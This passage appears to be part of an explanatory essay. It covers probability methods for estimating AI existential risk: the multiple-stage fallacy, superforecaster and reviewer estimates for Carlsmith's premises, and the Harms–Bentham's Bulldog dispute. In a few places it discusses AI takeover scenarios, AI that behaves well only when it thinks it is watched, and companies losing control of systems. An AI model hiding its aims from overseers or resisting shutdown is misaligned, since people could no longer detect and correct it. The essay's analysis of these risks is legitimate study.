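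Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is just the multiple-stage fallacy again, with survival as the outcome that needs 24 things to go right. She points out that a sceptic could have used the same argument against programs that generate pictures from text. Such a program seems unlikely to get everything right, since it has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours people find pleasing. But these abilities are not independent, and the programs work. Doomimir calls the question stupid and doesn't answer it.

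If each of 24 solutions has a 95 per cent chance of working and the solutions are independent, there is a 29 per cent chance that they all work. Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that developers understand their systems well, and that each solution has a 99.5 per cent chance of working if they do and a 54.5 per cent chance if they don't. Each solution still has a 95 per cent chance of working overall, but the chance that all 24 work rises to 80 per cent.

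Doomimir could still be right, because dependence between the problems cannot reduce the total risk below that of the most dangerous one. If one unforeseen problem has a 50 per cent chance of being fatal, the chance of catastrophe is at least 50 per cent, however closely the problems are linked. Simplicia's objection works against a long list of small risks, but Doomimir had not said how large each risk was.

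One reader of the dialogue suggested that the history of earlier problems could help settle the matter. If developers notice and fix each problem only after it has occurred, there is little reason to expect them to prevent the next one, which might be fatal. There is somewhat more reason for hope if they regularly prevent problems while the stakes are low, or if the problems never arise. This evidence bears on how success or failure with one problem changes the chance of success with the next, which the calculation has to include.

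### Inflating a risk by listing routes

Adding routes to catastrophe can exaggerate a risk, just as adding premises can understate it. The exaggeration is sometimes called a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in ten independent ways, and the right probability for each is 1 per cent. The chance of at least one is 9.6 per cent. Someone who is reluctant to assign very low probabilities and gives each route 5 per cent will get 40 per cent. Yudkowsky's remark about listing routes to success in cryonics describes the same effect.

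People rarely write down such a calculation. More often they call the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", meaning that catastrophe could happen in many ways, and leave the impression that the total probability must be high. Readers then have no individual probabilities to check, whereas Carlsmith's method at least shows them which numbers produce the result.

Overlap between routes causes a separate error. Adding up the probabilities of several routes gives the right total only if no two of them can happen together. For two routes A and B,

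P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

In the example with careless developers, the probabilities of the three routes add up to 60 per cent, but the chance of at least one is 34.6 per cent because the routes often happen together. Carlsmith's examples of missed routes overlap too. A laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity and then release it by accident. A forecaster who added the full probability of each route would count that future twice.

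Forecasters can test a list of routes for consistency by merging some of them, as they can with premises. Suppose someone gives 5 per cent each to a takeover that begins in a company, in a government and in a criminal group, and treats the three as mutually exclusive. They should then give 15 per cent to a takeover that begins in any of the three. If they say 6 per cent when asked about all three together, either the separate figures are too high or the merged question has made some of the danger easy to overlook.

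## Multiplied and direct estimates compared

Several people have estimated the risk in Carlsmith's argument both by multiplying the probabilities of its premises and by judging the outcome directly. The largest study was by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid the company $231,000 to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions.

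### Good Judgment's study

Twenty-one superforecasters gave probabilities in September 2022 for the six premises and for an existential catastrophe by that route. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. They worked alone at first, then moved to a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined them. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

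| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median working alone, 2022 | Median after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall forecast | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

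The superforecasters ended up more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their final medians imply about a 10 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage, not far below the 13.5 per cent implied by Carlsmith's figures. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what would happen after that damage. Carlsmith wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that the results had changed his views only somewhat. He regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40 per cent for that premise with his 95 per cent would raise the product of their estimates only to 0.5 per cent.

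In the final round, the median overall forecast was five times the product of the medians. When the superforecasters worked alone, it was lower than the product, at 0.3 per cent compared with 0.9 per cent. Neither difference is strong evidence about whether multiplying makes estimates too low, because a product of medians need not be anyone's estimate.

Good Judgment also asked for the chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 through loss of control of AGI. The median was 6 per cent. This is not a direct estimate of the outcome that had received 1 per cent, because the question allows 130 more years, assumes that AGI arrives and covers any loss of control, whether or not all six premises are true. The superforecasters also gave AGI by 2070 only a 40 per cent chance, half what they gave APS systems, so they probably had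 more capable AI in mind. Multiplying 40 per cent by 6 per cent gives a 2.4 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 followed by a catastrophe by 2200. The extra years and the wider outcome could explain why this is higher than 1 per cent.

### Each forecaster's two answers

The survey told forecasters about the multiple-stage fallacy, including that people might condition too weakly or avoid extreme probabilities. It then asked whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from the answer they would have given directly, and in which direction. This was not a neutral test, because the question suggested that the product might be too low and the forecasters had already worked through the six premises.

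In the first round, 13 of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall forecast that matched the product of their own probabilities for the six premises, apart from rounding. They had probably multiplied, or adjusted one answer to fit the other, so their overall forecasts cannot serve as a separate check. Two more gave only upper limits, of 1 and 0.5 per cent. The table lists the other six.

| Superforecaster | Product of own premises | Own overall forecast |
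|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 (average of two sets of answers) | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

Four of these overall forecasts are clearly higher than the product and one is lower, so most of the differences are in the direction that critics of multiplication expect. But slight underestimates of the premises cannot explain the two largest differences. Expert 9's first five premises multiply to 4.1 per cent, so the total for this route could not reach the overall forecast of 15 per cent even if disempowerment were certain to be a catastrophe. Expert 4's first four premises multiply to 2.4 per cent, already below the overall forecast of 5 per cent. These two forecasters may have counted other routes to catastrophe, or may not have treated the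 premises as conditional. They may also have misread the last premise, to which they gave 6 and 10 per cent, as a question about the total risk.

Open Philanthropy had earlier collected reviews from twelve other people, including AI researchers and academic philosophers. Nine of them gave a figure for every premise.

| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall forecast |
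|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
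| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Daniel Kokotajlo was the only one of the nine whose overall forecast was far from his product, and he gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason. Ben Garfinkel kept his product but was surprised by it. In the discussion under Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he wrote that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He allowed that the long list of premises might have biased him downwards, even if the argument really does have many separate requirements, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. A reader who merged the last three premises had expected 65 to 85 per cent but got about 50.

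All three had expected or preferred a higher figure than they got by multiplying. But people who get the answer they expected have little reason to comment on it, so these cases can't show how common the gap is.

### Medians, means and products

Suppose three forecasters each estimate two premises and multiply correctly. The first gives 90 and 40 per cent, the second 40 and 90, and the third 40 and 40. Their products are 36, 36 and 16 per cent, with a median of 36. But the median estimate for each premise is 40 per cent, and multiplying those medians gives 16 per cent. The whole difference comes from taking the median before multiplying rather than after.

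The median product can also be lower than the product of the medians. If the three give 90 and 10, 50 and 50, and 10 and 90 per cent, the median product is 9 per cent and the product of the medians is 25 per cent. The median depends only on the middle person's estimate, and a different person may be in the middle for each premise. The gap between 0.2 and 1 per cent in the final round could therefore have appeared even if every superforecaster had multiplied.

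Four ways of combining the same answers give quite different results. The table uses answers from the nine reviewers and the 20 superforecasters who gave a figure for every premise in the first round.

| Method | Nine reviewers | Twenty superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the individual products | 3.5% | 0.14% |
| Product of the median premises | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Product of the average premises | 5.6% | 0.9% |
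| Average of the individual products | 11.2% | 1.5% |

The averages follow a more regular pattern than the medians. For two premises, as with values sampled from ranges, the average of the products is higher than the product of the averages when the covariance is positive. Positive covariance here means that people who give one premise a high probability tend to give the other a high one too. Kokotajlo and Lifland give every premise a high probability, and their products make up nearly three-quarters of the reviewers' total. Averaging each premise separately mixes their figures with those of reviewers who expect the argument to fail somewhere, and the product of these averages is half the average of the products.

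A reader who thinks each of the nine reviewers equally likely to have the right figures should use 11.2 per cent. Multiplying the premises gives the same figure only if the reader puts more weight on Kokotajlo and Lifland as each premise is assumed true. Each starts with a weight of 11 per cent, and once the first four premises are assumed true, they have 59 per cent between them. With the weights at that stage, the probability of Disempowerment is 74 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the plain average of the nine answers.

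Giving every forecaster equal weight is a strong assumption. Two people account for about 80 per cent of the superforecasters' average of 1.5 per cent, so a reader with reason to distrust those two should arrive at a much lower estimate. The median is less sensitive to them because it ignores how high the highest forecasts are, but this is a drawback if those forecasts have a fair chance of being right.

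### Correlation between people

The 2023 LessWrong post that attributes low estimates mainly to conditional probabilities used the reviewers' figures as evidence. It converted each probability to log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent, and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive. If a coin toss had decided the sign of each one, the probability of 13 or more being positive would have been 0.4 per cent.

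The author said this result should be trusted "almost not at all". The 15 correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five of them. The author also doubted whether the table would have appeared in the post if it had shown the opposite. One anonymous reviewer's incomplete answers were left out. Soares had combined several premises, so the author divided his figures evenly among them, which automatically made his estimates high on every premise.

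Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy had picked some reviewers because it expected them to be more pessimistic or more optimistic than he was. A sample that includes committed people from both sides tends to show positive correlations between estimates for different premises, because pessimists assign most premises high probabilities and optimists assign them low ones.

For one pair of premises, Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, the nine reviewers' percentages have a correlation of 0.91, or 0.86 without Thorstad's extremely low answers. Among the 20 superforecasters, the correlation is only 0.17. Someone who saw only the reviewers' answers would think that views on these two premises nearly always go together.

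A high correlation between people's estimates for two premises is no evidence that any one of them has neglected the dependence between the premises. Suppose one person gives each premise 80 per cent, another gives each 20 per cent, and both believe the premises are independent. Their estimates are perfectly correlated across people, but given that belief, each person is right to multiply the two figures. Suppose instead that ten people all give the first premise 60 per cent, and the second 75 per cent if the first is true but 38 per cent if it is false. They all see a strong link between the premises, but there is no correlation across people to measure because they all give the same estimates.

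To show that someone adjusted the probability of a later premise too little for the earlier ones, a critic would need that person's probability for it both with and without assuming the earlier premises are true. The reviewers gave only the conditional probability. Their disagreement makes the premises dependent for a reader who is unsure which reviewer to believe. That reader should therefore multiply each reviewer's probabilities together and then average the products, rather than average each premise first.

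### People often overrate conjunctions

A conjunction is an outcome that requires several things to be true together, such as all of Carlsmith's premises. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions. In experiments for *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between gambles, one depending on a single event and the other on a series of events. Their choices implied that their estimate for the series was too close to the probability of each event in it. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

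Seven draws that each have a 90 per cent chance of success will all succeed about 48 per cent of the time. Someone whose estimate of that figure is pulled towards 90 per cent might bet on the series rather than on a coin toss, which has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If each premise sounds plausible, the same bias would make a direct estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe too high.

In other experiments, people estimate how likely someone is to have each of two attributes, and then how likely they are to have both. The estimate for both tends to be higher than the product of the two separate estimates. The higher estimate may be correct, though, if the attributes are correlated, for example if thoughtful people are also more likely to be intelligent.

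Dependence cannot excuse the conjunction fallacy, because no kind of dependence can make two things together more likely than one of them alone. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) describe, in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events*, a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which experienced doctors made this error about symptoms. Costello and Watts report that people make it 80 per cent of the time or more for some events, but very rarely for others.

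Fisk and colleagues think people make these judgements mostly by starting from the less likely of the two events and adjusting up or down almost at random, with no obvious influence from the other event. If people treat longer lists the same way, someone judging Carlsmith's argument directly might start from the least likely premise, at 40 per cent, and stay fairly close to it. That is a guess, since the theory is about pairs. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused another, and how people had to answer. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different settings, so an error measured with gambles may not carry over to a forecast about AI.

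### Unpacking survival or catastrophe

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, offers an explanation for the unpacking effect that Yudkowsky raised against Kaufman's cryonics estimates. It treats a judged probability as the support a person sees for one hypothesis, divided by the total support for that hypothesis and its rival. Support depends on how each hypothesis is described. Unpacking a hypothesis into parts usually increases its support, because people think of possibilities they had overlooked or give more weight to ones they already had in mind.

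Suppose a person sees one unit of support for catastrophe and nine for survival, and so gives catastrophe a probability of 10 per cent. That estimate can change without the person learning any new facts. If a list of ways humanity could survive raises the support for survival to 19 units, the probability of catastrophe falls to 5 per cent. If a list of ways to lose control instead doubles the support for catastrophe, the probability rises to 18 per cent.

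Carlsmith's list describes what must happen for a catastrophe, but each premise also brings to mind a way to avoid one. AI may stall, alignment may be manageable, or people may correct their mistakes. Asking about the premises one by one therefore unpacks survival, while Soares's list of things that must go right unpacks catastrophe. Support theory predicts that the two lists will produce different estimates, but it doesn't establish which is closer to the truth, because someone who had overlooked most of the ways to survive would give a better estimate after seeing them.

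### Experiments on when decomposition helps

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected that decomposing a problem into parts and multiplying the estimates would help only when the answer was extreme and very uncertain. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind, but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, and decomposition again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

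An AI catastrophe is uncertain, but "extreme" in this research usually means a quantity in the millions or more. People may have no feel for a number that large and still know roughly how big its parts are. Breaking a catastrophe forecast into parts doesn't help in this way with Disempowerment, because it is about as hard to judge as the catastrophe itself.

MacGregor warns in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the component estimates. If the probabilities for all six premises are each 10 per cent too low, their product is 47 per cent too low. If three are 10 per cent too low and three are 10 per cent too high, the product is only 3 per cent too low. A forecaster with a general bias towards optimism or pessimism is likely to make errors in the same direction.

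The experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* are more relevant to the dispute because they tested probability estimates. Graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more consistent than the direct ones when the students repeated the questionnaire, and more accurate as measured by the squared gap between each probability and the truth.

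This supports the use of conditional probabilities, but the method differs somewhat from Carlsmith's. It estimates the probability of an outcome both if a related event happens and if it doesn't, as the law of total probability requires, so it covers every way the outcome could occur. It also needs only a couple of conditional judgements for each question, whereas Carlsmith's argument needs a chain of them about an unfamiliar future. Consistency alone would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster can give the same biased answer every time.

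*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for research on whether decomposition improves forecasts. Its examples of the method include Carlsmith, Silver and Kaufman. Even with the experiments described above, there is still little evidence on whether decomposition helps with long lists of premises about a single future event.

### When the direct estimate is higher

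Errors in both multiplying and estimating directly can leave the direct estimate higher than the product. Costello and Watts explain conjunction errors by supposing that people reason according to probability theory but with random noise. In a simplified version, noise pulls every estimate, whether for a premise or for the whole outcome, a tenth of the way towards 50 per cent. The table shows the effect with six premises.

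| Correct conditional probability of each premise | Correct probability of all six | Result of multiplying | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 55% | 71% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 6.4% |

The direct estimate is higher in both rows. In the first, the multiplied probability is far too low because every premise was put at 90.5 per cent instead of 95. In the second, the multiplied probability is exactly right and the direct estimate is four times too high. A critic who knew only that the direct estimate was higher could not tell whether the premises were too low or people had overrated the conjunction.

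A forecaster can at least use the gap to work out how much his estimates have to change. Kokotajlo gave 77 per cent to Possibility and 65 per cent to catastrophe overall. If none of that 65 per cent comes from routes that skip a premise, his last five premises must average about 97 per cent, rather than the 89 per cent he gave them. He can then ask which of the five he would be willing to raise, starting with Alignment difficulty at 75 per cent. If he has no reason to raise any of them, he should either lower his overall forecast or name the routes that account for the other 21 percentage points.

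## A test case: the dispute over a 2.6 per cent estimate

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, which he still considered an appalling risk. He got the figure by multiplying probabilities, and explained why he thought he had avoided the multiple-stage fallacy.

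He listed five ways in which humanity could avoid catastrophe and gave each a chance of working. A catastrophe requires all five to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6 per cent.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance that it works, if those above have failed | Chance that it fails | Running product | Chance of catastrophe once it has failed |
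|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned AI | 70% | 30% | 27% | 9.6% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% | 8.1% | 32% |
| People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% | 80% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% | 100% |

The ordinary training he had in mind was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones people prefer. He thought this had made existing models friendly and would probably keep working. If it failed, researchers could still try to read a system's thoughts, build a lie detector for it, or use other AI systems to help with alignment research. He also expected AI to cause a disaster larger than Chernobyl before it could take over the world,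 and thought people would then probably ban AI.

### The defence

In his defence, Bentham's Bulldog said that he had estimated each safeguard on the assumption that the others had failed, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's, because once Trump had passed three stages, he would very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that had set off no alarms might still be unable to kill everyone.

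Bentham's Bulldog wrote that each probability was conditional on "the others" failing, but the chain rule only requires conditioning on the earlier ones failing. In the earlier example with six premises and a shared factor, a forecaster who conditioned each premise on all five others being true would get 52 per cent instead of the correct 26.6. "The others" was probably just loose wording. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the list with each step conditional on the earlier ones, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the restatement was accurate.

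The comparison with Silver is less convincing. Arbital mainly criticises the chance Silver gave Trump if he passed the first four stages. The equivalent figure here is the 32 per cent in the table, which is the chance of catastrophe if people build superintelligent agents and fail to align them, both with ordinary training and with everything else researchers could invent. Bentham's Bulldog therefore gives humanity a 68 per cent chance of escaping even then. If that is too generous, he has made Silver's mistake. He can't defend the figure by saying that the later steps still seem doubtful to him, because Silver's later steps also seemed doubtful to Silver.

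### Failures supposed and then forgotten

Harms replied in early 2026 with *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that Bentham's Bulldog had avoided the crudest mistakes, but accused him of all three errors that Yudkowsky had named. He first complained that people can tell themselves they are conditioning on the earlier stages without doing it.

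The reasons Bentham's Bulldog gave for his third step are the best evidence for the complaint. He supported his 70 per cent estimate for better alignment methods partly by saying that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and train it in many environments. But this step applies only if ordinary training has failed, and ordinary training includes those techniques. Harms called this double counting. Similarly, one reason for doubting that AI could kill everyone was that it might have to run experiments too conspicuous to hide. But that step applies only if people have already failed to notice the danger or failed to stop it.

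Some items on the list, such as a working lie detector and alignment research done largely by AI, would be new and so are not double counting. Harms objected to these on other grounds. He argued, for instance, that people could not trust an alignment plan from an AI unless they could already tell whether that AI was aligned. This disagreement is about research prospects, and a forecaster who conditioned perfectly could take either side.

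The commenter 1a3orn complained that Harms had read "RLHF" too narrowly, and that Bentham's Bulldog meant all the alignment methods developers now use. Harms conceded that he should have checked, although another commenter thought the review used the term inconsistently. The broader reading makes the 70 per cent for ordinary training easier to defend. It also makes the double counting worse, because more of the techniques listed under the third step would then belong to the second.

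Harms suggested merging the two alignment steps. If each has a 30 per cent chance of failing, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one works. He stressed that success requires the methods to arrive in time and developers to use them in every AI system that matters, even if safer systems cost more to build. A reader who would put the chance of success at 80 per cent when asked directly should put the total at 5.8 per cent, over twice the original estimate. If the second attempt at alignment adds nothing to the first, the total is 8.6 per cent.

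Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates and puts the risk at about 50 per cent, had also pressed Bentham's Bulldog on the fallacy in a debate, *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (Doom Debates, 2026), but did not convince him. Before the debate's release on 10 February, Shapira wrote under Harms's post that he had warned Bentham's Bulldog about the fallacy but, unlike Harms, hadn't been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages. The overlap between the second and third steps gives Bentham's Bulldog a specific objection to answer.

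### An outside view of every step

Harms next criticized Bentham's Bulldog for saying that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. An outside view judges a question by general considerations, such as what informed people think, and sets aside the details of the case. Harms thought that taking the outside view on each step was exactly what the warning about multiple stages is meant to prevent.

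His example concerns survival. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone asked about 2093 might know nothing in particular about that year and feel that 99 per cent is a reasonable answer. But if they give this answer for every year, the chance of surviving the century is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 per cent,

which leaves a 63 per cent chance of extinction.

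The mistake is to estimate the risk in 2093 without accounting for what people would have learned from surviving the previous 67 years. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to pose no danger or to carry a 2 per cent risk of extinction every year. The risk in the first year is 1 per cent. Anyone alive at the start of 2093 should be 79 per cent sure that there is no danger, and should put that year's risk at about 0.4 per cent. Over the century the chance of extinction is 43 per cent. It would be 63 per cent if the risk were known to be 1 per cent each year, because survival would then provide no new information about the risk.

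This example also supports Bentham's Bulldog's second point, because careless multiplication here makes the risk estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the same kind of overestimate.

The example may not describe what Bentham's Bulldog did. He gave specific reasons for all five of his figures. The sentence about the outside view comes from another part of his review, where he considers whether to raise his estimate because other people's are higher. He mentions Carl Shulman, a researcher who puts the risk at 20 per cent, and asks whether he is confident at ten-to-one odds that this figure is unreasonable. He answers that taking an outside view of each step would still leave him near his own estimate.

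It fails as an answer to that question because, as with Soares and Carlsmith, the weight on the more pessimistic view should grow as the safeguards fail. Suppose he gives one-eleventh of the weight to a view that puts the risk at 20 per cent and the rest to his own. His estimate should then be 4.2 per cent. If the other view reaches about 20 per cent by assigning 90, 70, 60, 60 and 90 per cent to the five failures, averaging the two views at each step with fixed weights and then multiplying gives only 3.4 per cent.

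### Shutdown as a list of its own

Harms challenged the 60 per cent chance of a shutdown by splitting it into five steps. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and then keep an existing technology banned more or less permanently. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps with an 80 per cent chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Replacing the 60 per cent with one in three would raise the total estimate from 2.6 to 4.4 per cent.

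Bentham's Bulldog could raise the same multiple-stage objection against Harms. Harms gave no reason for choosing 80 per cent, and the five conditions are plainly correlated, since a disaster big enough to unite governments would also be hard to miss. To get 60 per cent for the whole list, the five conditional probabilities need to average about 90 per cent. Harms's better argument is that governments might respond to an AI-made bioweapon by closing civilian projects and racing one another to build superintelligence themselves. The danger would then remain even though people had noticed it and acted.

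Another commenter defended the original calculation by arguing that if an argument for catastrophe has many requirements, there are many ways to survive. That is true of a fixed list of requirements, but each way to survive may have requirements of its own, as shutdown does.

### Misuse and gradual disempowerment

Bentham's Bulldog had already allowed for one route outside his list: he put the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 per cent, three times his figure for misaligned AI. Together the two come to nearly 11 per cent. Harms acknowledged the 8 per cent but thought misuse belonged in any verdict on the book, because its title would be just as true if people used the AI to build a bioweapon, though he admitted that this came close to changing the subject. The 2.6 per cent covers only misaligned AI, so a reader comparing it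 with anyone else's estimate has to check what that estimate covers.

Harms mentioned two more routes that the 8 per cent may not cover. Humanity could lose control gradually, without any AI launching a takeover. AI systems would outcompete people, and those who wanted to keep up would hand over more and more decisions. Or nearly all superintelligent systems could be aligned while a single rogue holds humanity hostage with a weapon that the others can't defend against.

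Bentham's Bulldog expects ordinary training to succeed in 63 per cent of all futures. If a single rogue system caused a catastrophe in one in 25 of those, that would add 2.5 percentage points and nearly double his estimate. He could reply that ordinary training counts as successful only if no such threat remains, as in Harms's agreed restatement. But then the 70 per cent has to cover every powerful system anyone builds, which makes it harder to defend.

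### What stronger links would do to the total

Suppose Harms is right that Bentham's Bulldog updated too little. If the failure of ordinary training raised the chance that better methods also fail from 30 to 60 per cent, and the chance that nobody shuts the AI down from 40 to 60, the total would be

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 7.8 per cent.

The table compares this with some other changes.

| Change to Bentham's Bulldog's figures | Chance of catastrophe |
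|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Better methods fail with 60% probability | 5.2% |
| Shutdown fails with 60% probability | 3.9% |
| Both of these | 7.8% |
| Better methods fail with 20% probability and shutdown with 30% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary training fails with 95% probability, and nothing else changes | 8.2% |
| Ordinary training fails with 95% probability, better methods and shutdown with 60% each | 24.6% |
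| Ordinary training fails with 30% probability, and every later safeguard is certain to fail | 27% |

A shared factor could justify raising the probability that better methods fail from 30 to 60 per cent. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that alignment is very hard, in which case ordinary training has a 90 per cent chance of failing and better methods have a 75 per cent chance. If alignment is easier, these chances fall to 10 and 15 per cent. Each kind of method then has a 30 per cent chance of failing overall, which is the figure Bentham's Bulldog gave for both. But once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is very hard rises to 75 per cent, and the chance that better methods fail rises to 60 per cent.

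Harms's account of how training goes wrong suggests a possible shared factor. He thinks that rewarding a system for answers people like can teach it to look good to them, and that smarter systems are harder to fool with tests. If training fails because systems behave well only when they think someone is watching, newer methods that also depend on watching them would probably fail for the same reason. The same behaviour would also mean that people saw fewer near misses, which would make a shutdown less likely.

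The same issue arises with a figure Bentham's Bulldog changed in January 2026. After learning that a powerful model could probably run on a personal computer, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI could kill or disempower everyone from 70 to 80 per cent, which raised the total from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. He mentions only that step in his note about the change, but an AI that can run on a personal computer is also much harder to shut down. If he had also raised the chance that shutdown fails from 40 to 50 per cent, the total would have been 3.2 per cent.

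A change in the opposite direction would make sense if ordinary training failed visibly, because companies would have a strong reason to spend more on alignment, and governments to step in. If this reduced the chance of failure to 20 per cent for better methods and 30 per cent for shutdown, the total would halve to 1.3 per cent. The direction of the correction therefore depends largely on whether people could see the failure, since an AI that hides its aims until it is powerful gives them no visible problem to work on.

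There is some recent evidence that people respond to visible failures. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help set the pace of AI progress, after a series of incidents in which companies lost control of their systems. The incidents made the blogger more hopeful that people would identify and stop a misaligned AI, but the blogger still gave this only a 30 per cent chance. Bentham's Bulldog gave shutdown twice that chance, and using the lower figure in his calculation would raise the total to 4.5 per cent. The economist Noah Smith also discussed why incidents of rogue AI might lower the risk, in Doom Debates' *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, although his own estimate had gone up.

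### How much of the gap is about method

The total for this list can't exceed 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent, however strongly the later steps depend on the failure of ordinary training. To get a higher figure, a critic has to dispute the 30 per cent chance that ordinary training fails, or name other routes to catastrophe. That 30 per cent comes from a view about what training does to AI systems. Weak conditioning can hardly explain it, because the estimate is conditional only on somebody having built superintelligence, which both sides think likely.

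The gap is small by Harms's minimum standard. He thinks anyone who gives catastrophe less than a 5 per cent chance if someone builds superintelligence is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's figure under that condition is 2.9 per cent. Doubling the chance that better methods fail would raise it to 5.8 per cent, so removing the double counting might be enough to meet the standard.

The gap between Bentham's Bulldog and Yudkowsky is much larger, though comparing 2.6 per cent with near certainty exaggerates it. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99 per cent sure of a catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, but Yudkowsky himself does not endorse that figure. The nearest equivalent for Bentham's Bulldog assumes that no better alignment methods are found and also that nobody shuts the AI down. He then gives ordinary training a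 30 per cent chance of failing and the AI an 80 per cent chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, for a combined probability of 24 per cent. If he became certain that ordinary training would fail, his estimate would rise to 80 per cent, which would close about three-quarters of the gap between 24 and 99.

Harms would replace the five steps with two. Humanity might not build superintelligence, perhaps because a warning shot frightens people into stopping, and if humanity does build it, things might be fine. If shutdown is counted in the first step, Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply an 85 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence and nobody stops it, and a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe if so. Most of his disagreement with Harms remains in this version, and two steps are too few for the number of steps to explain it. He has to believe that the AI would turn out aligned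 in about 96 per cent of the futures where superintelligence is built and not stopped.

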